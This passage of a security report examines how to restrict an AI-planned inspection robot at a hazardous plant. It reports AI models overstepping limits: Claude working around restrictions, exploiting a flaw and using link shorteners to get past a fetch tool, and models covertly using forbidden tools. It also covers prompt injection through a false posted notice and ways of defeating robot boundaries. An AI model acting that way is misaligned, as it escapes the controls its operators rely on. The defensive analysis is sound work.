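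A robot's privileges need to be reviewed in combination as well as individually. The IAEA wants operators to identify combinations of actions that could damage a facility, and even ten privileges form 45 pairs. Opening the solvent store and carrying a 10-kilogram load may each seem harmless, but together they let an outsider use the robot to remove a container of solvent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the same problem with AI agents in office systems, where a series of steps that were each authorised can produce a result that nobody approved.

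### The engineer who locked out San Francisco

A 2008 case shows what can happen when one person holds too much privilege. Terry Childs was the highest-level engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, according to Justia's copy of the appeal court's opinion in *P. v. Childs*. In 2005 the city assigned him to configure and run its fibre-optic network, FiberWAN.

Childs became the only person with administrative access. According to Midpage's summary of *People v. Childs*, he disabled password recovery on some devices and made the core devices run from memory that is erased when the power goes off. So anyone who restarted a core device to regain access risked wiping its settings. The city reassigned him in 2008 after disputes over access. At a meeting on 9 July, he gave his managers false passwords and refused to disclose the backups.

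For 12 days, nobody but Childs could administer a network used by more than 65 city departments, though it kept running, Courthouse News reports. A jury convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. He received a four-year prison sentence and an order to pay more than $1.4 million in restitution, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Childs* (2013).

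The IAEA advises operators to cancel a person's access when their position ends, and to change passwords, encryption keys and access codes. San Francisco could not do this because only Childs had the access needed to make the changes. He had concealed criminal convictions when he applied, so a better background check might have kept him out. But the city would still have relied on a single administrator, and an outsider who stole that administrator's password could have locked the city out too.

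The vendor's administrator account could give someone similar control over the inspection robot. An intruder who got into the account might change the other passwords before anyone at the plant noticed. The plant should have its own administrator account and keep a copy of the robot's settings somewhere that can't be accessed from the vendor's account.

### How access accumulates

Few employees take control as deliberately as Childs did. More often, they accumulate access because nobody takes back their old permissions, a process called privilege creep. An employee with too little access can't work and complains the same morning, so managers fix the problem quickly. Excess access builds up for years because nobody complains about it.

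The same bias affects robots' access, because people decide what robots may do. If the inspection robot's pass fails at a door, the round stops and somebody has to walk over, but a pass that also opens three doors the robot never uses doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The IAEA recommends a documented process for revoking access as well as granting it, and says operators should review the rules for an area whenever its processes or layout change.

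A robot's access can also grow when nobody changes its permissions. Suppose the vendor sends an update that teaches the robot to press buttons. The robot can enter the same rooms as before, but it can now switch off pumps it could previously only photograph. Monthly permission reviews may be enough for employees, who rarely gain a new physical ability overnight, but the plant would also need to review the robot's permissions after every update.

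Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend just-in-time access for AI agents. A system grants each permission when a task requires it and revokes it as soon as the task ends, so the agent has no standing privileges between tasks. Their proposal is for business software, but it suits a robot that follows a timetable.

### What the inspection robot needs

The robot has both digital and physical privileges. The digital ones are its passwords and keys, the data it can read or send, and the commands it can give to other systems. The physical ones are the doors it can open, the tools it can hold, the load it can carry, and its speed, force and reach. An IT department that listed only the robot's accounts would miss its ability to turn a manual valve.

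Physical privileges interact in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a valve wheel has a radius of 0.15 metres and takes 30 newton metres of torque to turn. The force needed at the rim is:

30 ÷ 0.15 = 200 newtons

If a safety controller limits the arm to 100 newtons, the robot cannot turn the wheel by its rim. But if the robot wedges a bar into the wheel and pushes half a metre from the centre, it needs much less force:

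30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 newtons

The force limit therefore protects the valve only if the robot cannot get a suitable bar. A plant relying on the limit would have to control what the robot can pick up.

The table below applies least privilege to the robot's work. The third column is an estimate of the access a busy plant might grant for convenience, not a survey finding.

| Task | Privilege needed | Privilege probably granted | Who or what enforces the limit | When it expires |
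|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read gauges in the pump house | The pump-house door and the camera, with the arm folded | Every door on the round, at all hours | The plant's door system; the safety controller for the arm | When the robot leaves, or after 20 minutes |
| Look for leaks in the solvent store | The store door and slow walking | The store door and permission to turn any valve | The door system; locks on the valves | When the robot leaves, or after 30 minutes |
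| Close one dripping valve | That valve, in the closing direction only | All valves, in both directions | A valve lock that the control room releases | When the valve is shut, or after 10 minutes |
| Send recordings | A link to one server in the plant | A permanent link to the vendor's cloud | The plant's network gateway | When the transfer ends |
| Install an update | Permission to change software while the robot is parked | A permanent administrator account for the vendor | The gateway and a maintenance technician | When the technician has checked the new version |
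| Diagnose a fault remotely | Permission to read the robot's logs | Live video and full remote control | The gateway | At the end of a booked session |

Setting these limits requires some knowledge of the plant's processes. A robot permitted only to close valves could still do harm, because closing the cooling-water valve on a reactor could be more dangerous than opening a drain. The control room should therefore permit the robot to operate a particular valve for a particular reason.

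A rough calculation shows how much the plant might gain. Suppose the site has 40 manual valves that the robot could turn, six of them in the solvent store. With standing permission, the robot has access to:

40 valves × 24 hours = 960 valve-hours a day

If it instead receives permission for the six valves during four half-hour visits, it has access to:

6 valves × 0.5 hours × 4 visits = 12 valve-hours a day

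This is an 80-fold reduction, but the benefit is smaller against a patient attacker, who can wait for the next visit. The time limit mainly stops someone who gains control at an arbitrary moment and has to act quickly. The more reliable benefit is that the other 34 valves stay out of reach at all times. Releasing one valve at a time, as in the table, would reduce the robot's access further.

### The confused deputy

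An outsider can misuse even perfectly chosen permissions. The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident involving a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler was allowed to write to a directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory contained the company's billing file.

Users could ask the compiler to save debugging information in a file of their choice. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the computer checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's.

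The visitor who tapes a false notice to the wall of the solvent store exploits the robot in the same way. The visitor never gains permission to operate the valves, but the notice leads the planner to use the robot's permission.

Hardy favoured solving this with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file. At the plant, a supervisor's work order could carry a token that allows the robot to close valve three once. The notice on the wall carries no token, so the valve lock would reject any command based on it.

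This works well when the supervisor knows exactly what needs doing. It works less well for an order such as "close any valve that is dripping", because the supervisor has to issue tokens for all six valves and let the planner choose among them. A visitor could then splash water under a valve that should stay open, and the robot would have a valid token to shut it and would do so.

Least privilege limits the damage a misled robot can do but does not prevent the misuse. An outsider can do less with a more precise order, but precise orders also remove some of the reason for buying a robot with an AI planner.

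### Limits in the planner

The planner is the easiest place to put limits, because a supervisor can add an instruction such as "never open valves without approval" without installing anything. But jailbreaks, prompt injection and direct calls to the robot's skills can bypass such an instruction.

There is evidence that AI models sometimes get round restrictions even when no outsider is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's model, Claude, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

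According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of these incidents were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The report describes incidents the company found, so it does not establish how often a model would break a rule. Pistillo and colleagues also cite experiments in which models covertly tried to use tools that were off limits to them.

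None of these models was controlling a robot, but an outsider might benefit from the same persistence in a robot's planner. If the outsider persuaded the planner that a valve had to be open, and the planner found the usual door locked, it might look for another way in without further instructions. The operator should treat rules in the planner as a way to reduce mistakes, and should enforce the limits that matter outside the planner.

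The link-shortening incidents show that enforcing a limit outside the model is not always enough. A shortened link hides its destination, so a filter that checks only the address as written can miss a forbidden page. A robot's command filter could fail in the same way if it blocked "open valve three" but allowed "push the lever on the left", which might open the same valve. A lock on the valve works regardless of how the command is worded.

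### Limits in the firmware and in the building

Limits in the robot's firmware are harder to bypass with written or spoken instructions. The firmware could stop the robot from walking past a boundary on its map or raising its arm above a certain height, whatever the planner commands. This would protect the plant against the notice on the wall if the dangerous action was outside the limit. Someone with root access, which researchers have gained on several Unitree robots, might still be able to change the limit, and the vendor could remove it by mistake in an update.

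Doors and valves that the plant controls stay locked even if an outsider takes over every computer in the robot, because the control room operates the locks. The plant can also test the locks without understanding the robot's AI model.

But the lock is independent only if the vendor's cloud service does not issue the robot's door permissions. The IAEA advises operators to protect the systems that grant access permissions and the equipment that produces badges. It also says authorised staff should test access-control equipment after maintenance, before returning it to use. A plant should protect the system that issues the robot's permissions at least as carefully as it protects the robot.

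The work schedule needs protection for the same reason. If the plant's door system automatically gave the robot access for every round scheduled in the vendor's cloud, an intruder in that cloud could get the robot into the solvent store at three in the morning by adding a leak check. The IAEA suggests that operations staff approve a daily or weekly schedule of activities. The plant could let the vendor propose rounds, but the door system should accept only those that a supervisor has approved.

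A plant with hundreds of manual valves will not fit a remotely controlled lock to each one because of the cost. It could start with the valves that could cause a serious release, and use an ordinary padlock for any that the robot never needs to turn. For the rest, it would have to rely on weaker limits in the firmware or accept the risk.

This evidence partly supports both views of the robot. Engineers who regard it as equipment are right that narrow permissions hold best when something outside the robot enforces them. But that enforcement can't correct a permission that should not have been granted, and people tend to grant too many, as supporters of the insider view would expect.

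### Where robots are easier or harder to restrict than people

A plant can restrict a robot in ways that few employees would tolerate, because a robot has no morale to protect. It can cancel every permission between tasks, remove the gripper on days when the robot only reads gauges, and reduce its access overnight because of a rumour about a software flaw. An employee might take such treatment as an accusation. The IAEA advises employers to maintain staff loyalty through good working conditions and recognition, so excessive restrictions on staff could make the insider threat worse.

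A robot's access is harder to limit when it has a general-purpose body. A fixed welding arm can do only a few things, so its designers can list most of the ways it might cause harm. A humanoid that can hand over tools can also pull a cable, wedge a door or use a bar to get around its force limit. Software permissions do not remove these abilities. A plant that needs only gauge readings might do better to buy a robot without an arm, so that an outsider cannot misuse one, although the robot would be less flexible.

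Vendor accounts are another difficulty. A robot's vendor may need deep access to repair and update it, including the ability to change how it makes decisions, while employees can do their jobs without giving any outside party that kind of access to themselves. The IAEA notes that vendors may want to keep remote access throughout the life of a computer system, and says operators should grant it only in accordance with the risk. An escort can watch a visitor's hands, but the IAEA warns that escorts don't give computer systems sufficient protection.

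The plant can keep the vendor's account disabled by default and enable it for booked sessions while the robot is parked. Urgent security fixes would then have to wait for someone at the plant to open a session. That delay is reasonable at a site with dangerous chemicals, as long as somebody is on call to open one.

Access limits are hardest to maintain in an emergency. During a leak, plant staff may want the robot to go wherever it can be useful, and nobody will have time to approve each door. The IAEA says access rules should also cover emergencies and system outages. If a gas alarm automatically gave the robot access to the whole site, an outsider who could set off the alarm could obtain that access too. It would be safer for control room staff to grant emergency access themselves, to named areas and for a set time.

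## Whether a second person or robot adds protection

Even a tightly restricted robot keeps some dangerous permissions, such as turning valves, because it needs them to do its work. Nuclear sites face a similar problem with staff who handle plutonium, and one of their safeguards is the two-person rule, under which nobody does such work alone. The chemical plant could pair its inspection robot with a second robot or a technician, or it could require two people to approve the robot's actions. Each arrangement helps only if an outsider who defeats one member of the pair has not also defeated the other.

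### What the rule requires

The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in the inner area of a nuclear facility, and gives the two-person rule as one way to provide it. Both people must be authorised and competent, and must have an unobstructed view of each other and of the nuclear material. They must also be able to recognise an unauthorised act or an incorrect procedure and report it in time for responders to prevent a theft.

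The two-person rule works only while both people stay alert. The IAEA warns that long friendship or association can make them complacent, so managers should rotate the members of each team whenever possible. It also wants operators to investigate any attempt to defeat the rule.

Records can easily suggest that these conditions are met when they are not. A door log would show two technicians entering the solvent store together even if they then worked with their backs to each other, which would not satisfy the IAEA.

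### Doel 4 and the NSA

On 5 August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in northern Belgium. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* reported that the oil had escaped through an undamaged valve and that the regulator suspected a deliberate act. About 65,000 litres leaked in 37 minutes, and repairs would cost an estimated 30 million euros, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, puts the total economic damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars because the plant was shut for months. He writes that an insider opened a locked valve, and that by late 2016 nobody knew who had done it or why. The sabotage could not have released radioactivity, but it was done by opening a valve, and the inspection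 robot can open valves too.

Belgium's nuclear regulator responded with more cameras, changes to the badge system and a "four eyes" principle. Under this principle, employees could enter certain areas only in pairs, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. A parliamentary subcommittee's report, Dierick (2015), *État des lieux de la sécurité des centrales nucléaires belges*, records that the regulator's head, Jan Bens, described the principle to the subcommittee as a double visual check of all operations. A visual check is stricter, because it requires the second person to watch the valve, while a pair that only has to enter together could work at opposite ends of a turbine hall. It is hard to tell how well either version works, because such sabotage was rare even before the rule.

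The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted the two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. In July 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that administrators could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* reports that he had some 15,000 sites to fix and that some small ones had only one administrator. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a report that the agency had also locked its server rooms and required a two-person team to enter them.

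Three years later, the US Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centres. Staff followed a consistent process for authorising entry. But the auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and judged that the agency was not overseeing people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough. Two administrators could therefore follow the rule when entering, then lose sight of each other inside, where either could open an unlocked rack.

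### Double checks in hospitals

Neither case gives a measure of how often a second person catches anything. Hospitals have better figures, because many of them require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two:

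(2.98 − 2.12) ÷ 2.98 = 29% fewer errors

If the second nurse had caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3. The researchers who ran the comparison questioned whether such a small improvement mattered clinically.

Other evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in the review did not define or investigate whether the second nurse checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites what appears to be the same review as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective, which is a stronger conclusion than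 insufficient evidence supports.

Much of the disappointment with double-checking may come from a lack of independence. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, whereas in a primed check the first nurse gives the answer and asks for agreement. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports adherence above 90% in research where only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, and primed checks brought no significant benefit.

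Repetition makes second checks even less careful. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the process behind the required second signature "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

All these studies concern mistakes, not deliberate harm. A nurse who misreads a label is not trying to hide it, whereas a saboteur can wait until a colleague looks away, so a second person may catch a smaller share of malicious acts than of mistakes. But a witness may deter some people from trying, and error rates would not capture that effect. An outsider who steers a robot from another country has much less reason to fear a witness. A plant therefore cannot use the hospital figures to estimate how often a second person would stop sabotage,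 but the figures are a good reason to doubt a check in which the second person only confirms what the first has said.

### When extra guards reduce security

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make a site less secure. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Any extra guard might be working for the enemy. Guards may also make less effort because they expect a colleague to act, which Sagan calls social shirking, and the people running a site may take more risks because they feel safer, which he calls overcompensation.

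Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested these ideas in a computer simulation. Infiltration made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking added to the problem. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. Real cases give some support to the concern about infiltration. In a database cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear facilities.

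Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that no public data showed how strong these effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieves nothing. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so that it never falls to zero.

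The choice between the models hardly matters for a pair. If the two guards fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does the job is:

Sagan's model: 1 − (1 − 0.60)² = 84%

Bunn's model: 1 − (1 − 0.6375)² = 87%

Both results are better than the 75% for a guard working alone. A second person is therefore worth having even if both people become somewhat less vigilant, provided that the same adversary does not control or deceive both. However, these results come only from models. In a 2017 talk transcribed by CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them realise that "we actually lacked good, empirical work on insider threats".

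### Two robots

Suppose the valve lock in the solvent store opens only when two robots agree. Engineers who want to know how often a pair of devices will fail together use a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of failures that affect both at once. If p is the probability that an attack defeats one robot, then:

P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers failures with a shared cause, and the squared term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.5:

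P(both) = 0.005 + 0.005² ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

If the robots were independent, the attack's chance of success would be 0.01², or 0.01%. The second robot only halves the chance of success, when the plant might have expected it to make success 100 times less likely.

The β of 0.5 is only an illustration. For two robots from one fleet, β could be much closer to 1, the value at which the second robot adds nothing, because one stolen key may work on both and a hijacked robot may be able to attack its neighbour. The IAEA likewise warns that an insider with privileged computer access might remotely compromise physically separate equipment at the same time. If the plant bought the second robot from a different maker and β fell to 0.1, the probability would be about 0.11%, roughly nine times lower than with one robot.

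The plant also has to decide whether both robots must agree or either can act. If either robot can open the valve by itself, an outsider needs to defeat only one of them:

P(at least one) = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.015, or 1.5%

The second robot has then raised the risk by half, much as an extra guard can in Sagan's argument.

Buying from two makers does not guarantee independence. Both makers might build their planners on the same language model, or on different models that learned from much of the same text, and both robots would read the same false notice on the wall. The plant could estimate the overlap by showing 1,000 false notices to each planner. If each obeyed ten, and the two failed independently, the expected number that fooled both would be:

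1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1

If five notices fooled both, β would be about 0.5 for that kind of attack. The test would not measure β for attacks that use stolen keys or altered firmware.

Even robots that share no security flaw might check each other badly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared AI agents working alone with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety.

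Programs written by teams generally caught fewer cases than programs written by a single agent. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, which is much like the shirking Sagan described among guards.

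The researchers then tried several remedies. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it.

This is indirect evidence about robots. All the agents were versions of Claude, none was under an outsider's control, and the teams divided up a job instead of watching one another do it. The effect also varied in size, and Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points when the task was to recommend news articles. But a plant should not assume that two robots will check each other just because either would have checked its own work. If it uses two, it should make one explicitly responsible for checking what the other is about to do to the plant.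 That would reduce neglect, but it would not help if an outsider controlled the robot doing the checking.

### A robot and a technician

A technician shares no firmware or keys with the robot, so an attack on the fleet does not compromise both of them. This independence is the main reason to prefer a person to a second robot, but it disappears if the technician relies on the robot for the facts. For example, when the robot reports that valve three is dripping and asks permission to close it, the technician is already primed to agree.

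People who supervise a reliable machine also tend to stop looking closely. A technician who approves 20 valve operations a week will approve about 1,000 a year, perhaps without ever seeing a malicious one. The plant could measure this problem by having the robot occasionally ask to turn the wrong valve, with that valve locked, and recording how often the technician objects. If technicians approve half of these requests, a second person stops only about half of errors that obvious.

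A technician who notices something wrong must also be able to stop it. Grabbing a robot's moving arm is dangerous, and an emergency stop helps only if the technician can reach it in time and the outsider can't disable it. The oil at Doel took 37 minutes to drain, but a robot may need only seconds to open a valve. It is safer to keep the valve locked until the technician has inspected it and released the lock, because it then stays locked if the technician is doubtful, distracted or frightened and does nothing.

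A robot should not count as the second person when a technician enters the store, even if the plant is short of staff. A technician who wanted to sabotage the store would normally have to recruit or evade a colleague. If the colleague were replaced by a robot, the technician might need only its password, and one person would then control both members of the pair. The robot's camera could still be a useful addition, since the IAEA accepts automated surveillance as a way to watch an area.

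### Two people who authorise the robot

The plant could instead have two people approve the robot's action remotely, without entering the store. This fails if both rely on the robot's video, because an outsider who controls that feed can deceive two honest people by falsifying it. One approver should read the tank level and pressure from fixed instruments, while the other checks the valve through a camera that the plant controls. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

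They also need to approve something specific. At the NSA sites with unlocked racks, the rule controlled entry but not what people did inside. Similarly, two people who approve "a visit to the solvent store" don't control what the robot does with its arm there. Each approval should be as narrow as the robot's own permission for a valve, and the valve lock should check both approvals itself.

Two approvers offer little protection if an adversary controls both. Bunn's 2017 paper describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped two managers' families, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. Bunn also cites a study of major non-nuclear thefts in which cases with several insiders were somewhat more common than cases with one. Rotating the approvers makes coercion harder if outsiders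 cannot find out who will be on duty.

### Acts that should need two people

If every movement of the robot needed two approvals, staff would soon sign out of habit, as they did on the children's wards. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors more effectively than units that double-checked every drug. The units may have differed in other ways, but the result supports requiring two approvals only for acts that could cause serious harm and are hard to reverse.

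At the chemical plant, reading gauges and taking photographs would not need a second approval. The acts in the table below would need one. The last row applies to a nuclear site.

| Act | What one person must see | What the other must see |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a valve that holds back solvent | Tank level and pressure on fixed instruments | The valve and its number, in person or through the plant's own camera |
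| Changing the safety controller's limits | The old and new settings, read directly from the controller | A physical test in which the robot stops where it should |
| Installing new software across the fleet | The version and signature, checked outside the robot | Test results from one robot that already runs it |
| Giving the robot access to another hazardous area | The work order that requires it | The door system's own list of what the robot can already open |
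| Working next to nuclear material | The robot, the material and the other person | The same things, from another position |

One person should be able to stop the robot without a second approval, because otherwise an outsider could keep it running by distracting one of the two people. Closing the wrong valve can also be dangerous, so the plant should decide in advance which valves one person may order the robot to close during a leak.

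Where a plant can fit an interlock, it is more reliable than a second person, as engineers who regard the robot as equipment argue. A second person is most useful for decisions that no interlock can make, such as whether to open a valve today that is safe to open on most days.

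## Whether zones hold against a machine that moves and transmits

Zones, both physical areas and network segments, limit how far an intruder can get when other protections fail. They work best when computers stay where the plant installed them. The inspection robot is a mobile computer, so it can get past a firewall by physically entering the area where the protected network is.

### How walls and firewalls fit together

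Nuclear sites grade their physical areas by the harm someone could do there. A limited access area surrounds the nuclear buildings, and a protected area inside it has a physical barrier and stricter checks. Within the protected area, inner areas hold the nuclear material most useful for a weapon, and vital areas contain equipment that a saboteur could damage to cause a serious release of radioactivity.

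Network zones apply the same idea to computers, and IEC 62443 calls the controlled links between zones conduits. The IAEA's (2022) guidance on computer security at nuclear facilities gives an example with five security levels. Level 1, the strictest, covers systems such as those that protect the reactor. Level 2 covers operational control, level 3 process supervision in the control room, level 4 work orders and maintenance records, and level 5 office computers. IEC 62443 numbers its levels in the opposite order, so higher numbers are stricter.

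Data can leave level 1 but not enter it. A plant can enforce this with a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, so an engineer in the office can read a reactor's temperature but can't send the reactor a command. Levels 1 and 2 allow no remote maintenance, and only level 5 allows internet access.

The network boundary depends on the physical one. A firewall is little use if a visitor can plug a laptop in behind it, so the strictest zones also need locked cabinets and blocked ports. An office zone may need only a strict network boundary.

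The inspection robot has no obvious place in this scheme. It needs the internet to reach the vendor's cloud service, which would put it at level 5 with the office computers. But it also turns valves, which is more like the work of a level 2 control system. At level 2, it could not use the cloud service or the vendor's remote maintenance. The IAEA advises against any direct path through several zones. A level 5 robot that can press buttons on a level 2 control panel creates such a path, and no firewall will record it.

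The IAEA's guidance on which way data should flow also creates a conflict for some robots. For systems that control something, the IAEA wants data to flow only out of the strictest zone, so that nobody outside can send commands. For zones that only manage sensitive information, it wants data to flow only in, so that the information can't leave. A robot that turns valves and photographs a vital area needs both protections, so it can't have any data link across the zone boundary.

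The IAEA is revising its main recommendations on physical protection, which date from 2011. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, calls the existing text on computer systems too narrow. It proposes that the designers of a nuclear facility take account of any networked device planned for use there. The rule would cover inspection robots, but it would do little for older plants whose designers never expected robots.

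### Carrying a connection into an isolated area

Some sensitive networks have no permanent connection to anything else, so staff bring in updates on discs or USB sticks. The IAEA points out that this gives an adversary an opportunity. A robot that enters several times a day could provide many more.

To attack an isolated computer this way, an outsider has to control the robot, get it into the right room and connect it to the computer. Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can take control of robots, but there is much less evidence that they can connect one to an isolated computer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a G1 robot could attack systems inside an isolated site, but their hacking agent only prepared attacks on the manufacturer's cloud service. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* says that a compromised robot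 can break into other systems on its network, but it also reports that the researchers did not carry out their attacks.

None of these researchers took a robot into an isolated area and used it to break into a computer there, so this part of the threat is plausible but undemonstrated. Laflamme did use one G1 to attack another in the same room, but his target had the same known flaws and a working radio, and a computer in an isolated area might have neither.

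If the computer has no radio, the robot would have to plug something in or persuade somebody else to do it. Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tested persuasion with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled remotely by an operator. They recruited four people in a public library and told them the robot would train them as office cleaners. All four put a stray USB stick into a laptop because it was on the robot's list of chores. The researchers caution that the volunteers may have been obeying the experimenters rather than the robot, and trained staff at a nuclear plant ought to be warier than library visitors.

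Stealing information is easier, because the robot doesn't have to connect to anything in the room. It can film a control panel, store the video and transmit it later. The G1 has 32 gigabytes of storage, or 256,000 megabits. If the video takes up 4 megabits per second, that is enough for:

256,000 ÷ 4 = 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours

The robot's own software uses some of that space, but the rest could still hold many rounds. Walls that block radio signals would only delay the leak until the robot walked out.

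### The list of prohibited items

The IAEA recommends searching people, vehicles and packages that enter protected and inner areas, and says operators should list prohibited items. The list may include computers, phones, tablets and other devices with cameras, as well as unauthorised tools. The inspection robot contains most of these things and needs some of them to do its job.

| Item the plant may prohibit | Equivalent part of the robot | Can the robot work without it? |
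|---|---|---|
| Device with a camera | Inspection and navigation cameras | Not if it reads gauges |
| Computer | Processor and storage | No |
| Phone | Microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and any mobile modem | Often, if it can store its recordings |
| Unauthorised tool | Gripper and whatever it holds | Yes, on rounds that involve only looking |

The IAEA says there should be a procedure for approving exceptions, such as radioactive sources for calibrating instruments. A guard can check a calibration source against its paperwork, but it is much harder to check that a robot is photographing only the gauges.

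The robot is also awkward to search. It will set off any metal detector, so guards can't use one to find metal objects hidden inside it. They could instead weigh the robot, look in its compartments and compare it with photographs of the approved model. They should also search it on the way out, because the IAEA warns that shielding can hide stolen nuclear material from radiation detectors, and a robot contains plenty of metal that could act as shielding.

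A plant that applied its staff rules strictly would have to refuse the robot entry, so it could admit the robot only by ignoring those rules. The rules therefore need more than small changes to work for robots, as engineers who regard a robot as equipment would expect.

Removing unnecessary parts is the most reliable change, because software can't switch on a microphone that has been removed. The G1 has two microphones and a satellite-positioning receiver, none of which it would need to read gauges indoors. The cameras are harder to remove. A plant could replace some of them with a laser scanner, which can't read a screen but would still produce a detailed map of the room.

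Covering a camera protects one room at a time. A guard could cap the inspection camera before the robot crosses a control room and uncap it on the far side, but a robot that navigates by camera needs its navigation cameras uncovered. A motorised shutter gives no protection if the robot's computer controls it, since an outsider who controls that computer can open the shutter.

Switching off the radios in software has the same weakness. The plant would have to unplug the radio modules or fit a switch that cuts their power. The IAEA already considers wireless links problematic in systems at the strictest level, because it is hard to draw a secure boundary around the links. Without a radio, however, the control room loses contact with the robot during its round, and stored recordings can still leak afterwards.

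Keeping the robot in one zone permanently, with its radios removed, also reduces the risk from its stored recordings. The robot could upload its pictures by cable to a server inside the zone, which could send only the gauge readings out through a data diode. A pressure reading reveals far less than a photograph of the panel it came from. The plant would need a separate robot for each such zone, and staff would still have to bring in updates. The extra cost is easier to justify at a nuclear fuel plant than at a furniture warehouse.

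An escort is cheaper if the robot visits a sensitive area only occasionally. The escort can see where the robot goes but not whether it is transmitting, so the plant should disconnect the radios before an escorted visit too.

### Lines on a map and locked doors

Many mobile robots let their owner mark places on the robot's map that it must not enter. This virtual boundary costs almost nothing, and a supervisor can move it in a minute. It works well for keeping a properly working robot out of a wet corridor, but an outsider who controls the robot's main computer can erase it. The outsider could also leave the boundary in place and shift the map by three metres, and the supervisor's screen would then not show the robot crossing it.

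| Boundary | If an outsider takes over the robot's computer | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Line on the robot's own map | Fails | A mistake in the map |
| Door that opens whenever the robot asks | Fails | Anyone who can imitate the robot's request |
| Door with a reader and lock that the plant controls | Holds where the robot has no permission | A person who holds the door, or an intruder in the door system |
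| Wall or gate that the robot can't open | Holds | A person who carries the robot through or props the gate open |

A separate reader on the wall identifies the robot's pass, but not who is steering the robot. An outsider who has taken control can therefore take the robot through any door its pass opens at that moment, and the locks protect only the rest of the site. Locks are still far better than a line on a map, which protects nothing after a takeover.

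Barriers also have to suit the machine. A kerb that stops a wheeled robot won't stop one with legs, and a turnstile designed for adults may leave a gap big enough for a four-legged robot.

A robot with a valid pass can also let someone else in. The robot may take ten seconds to walk through a doorway, which gives an accomplice time to follow. A small lobby with two doors that never open at the same time would make this harder, especially if a guard can see inside through the plant's own camera.

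### When people hold the door

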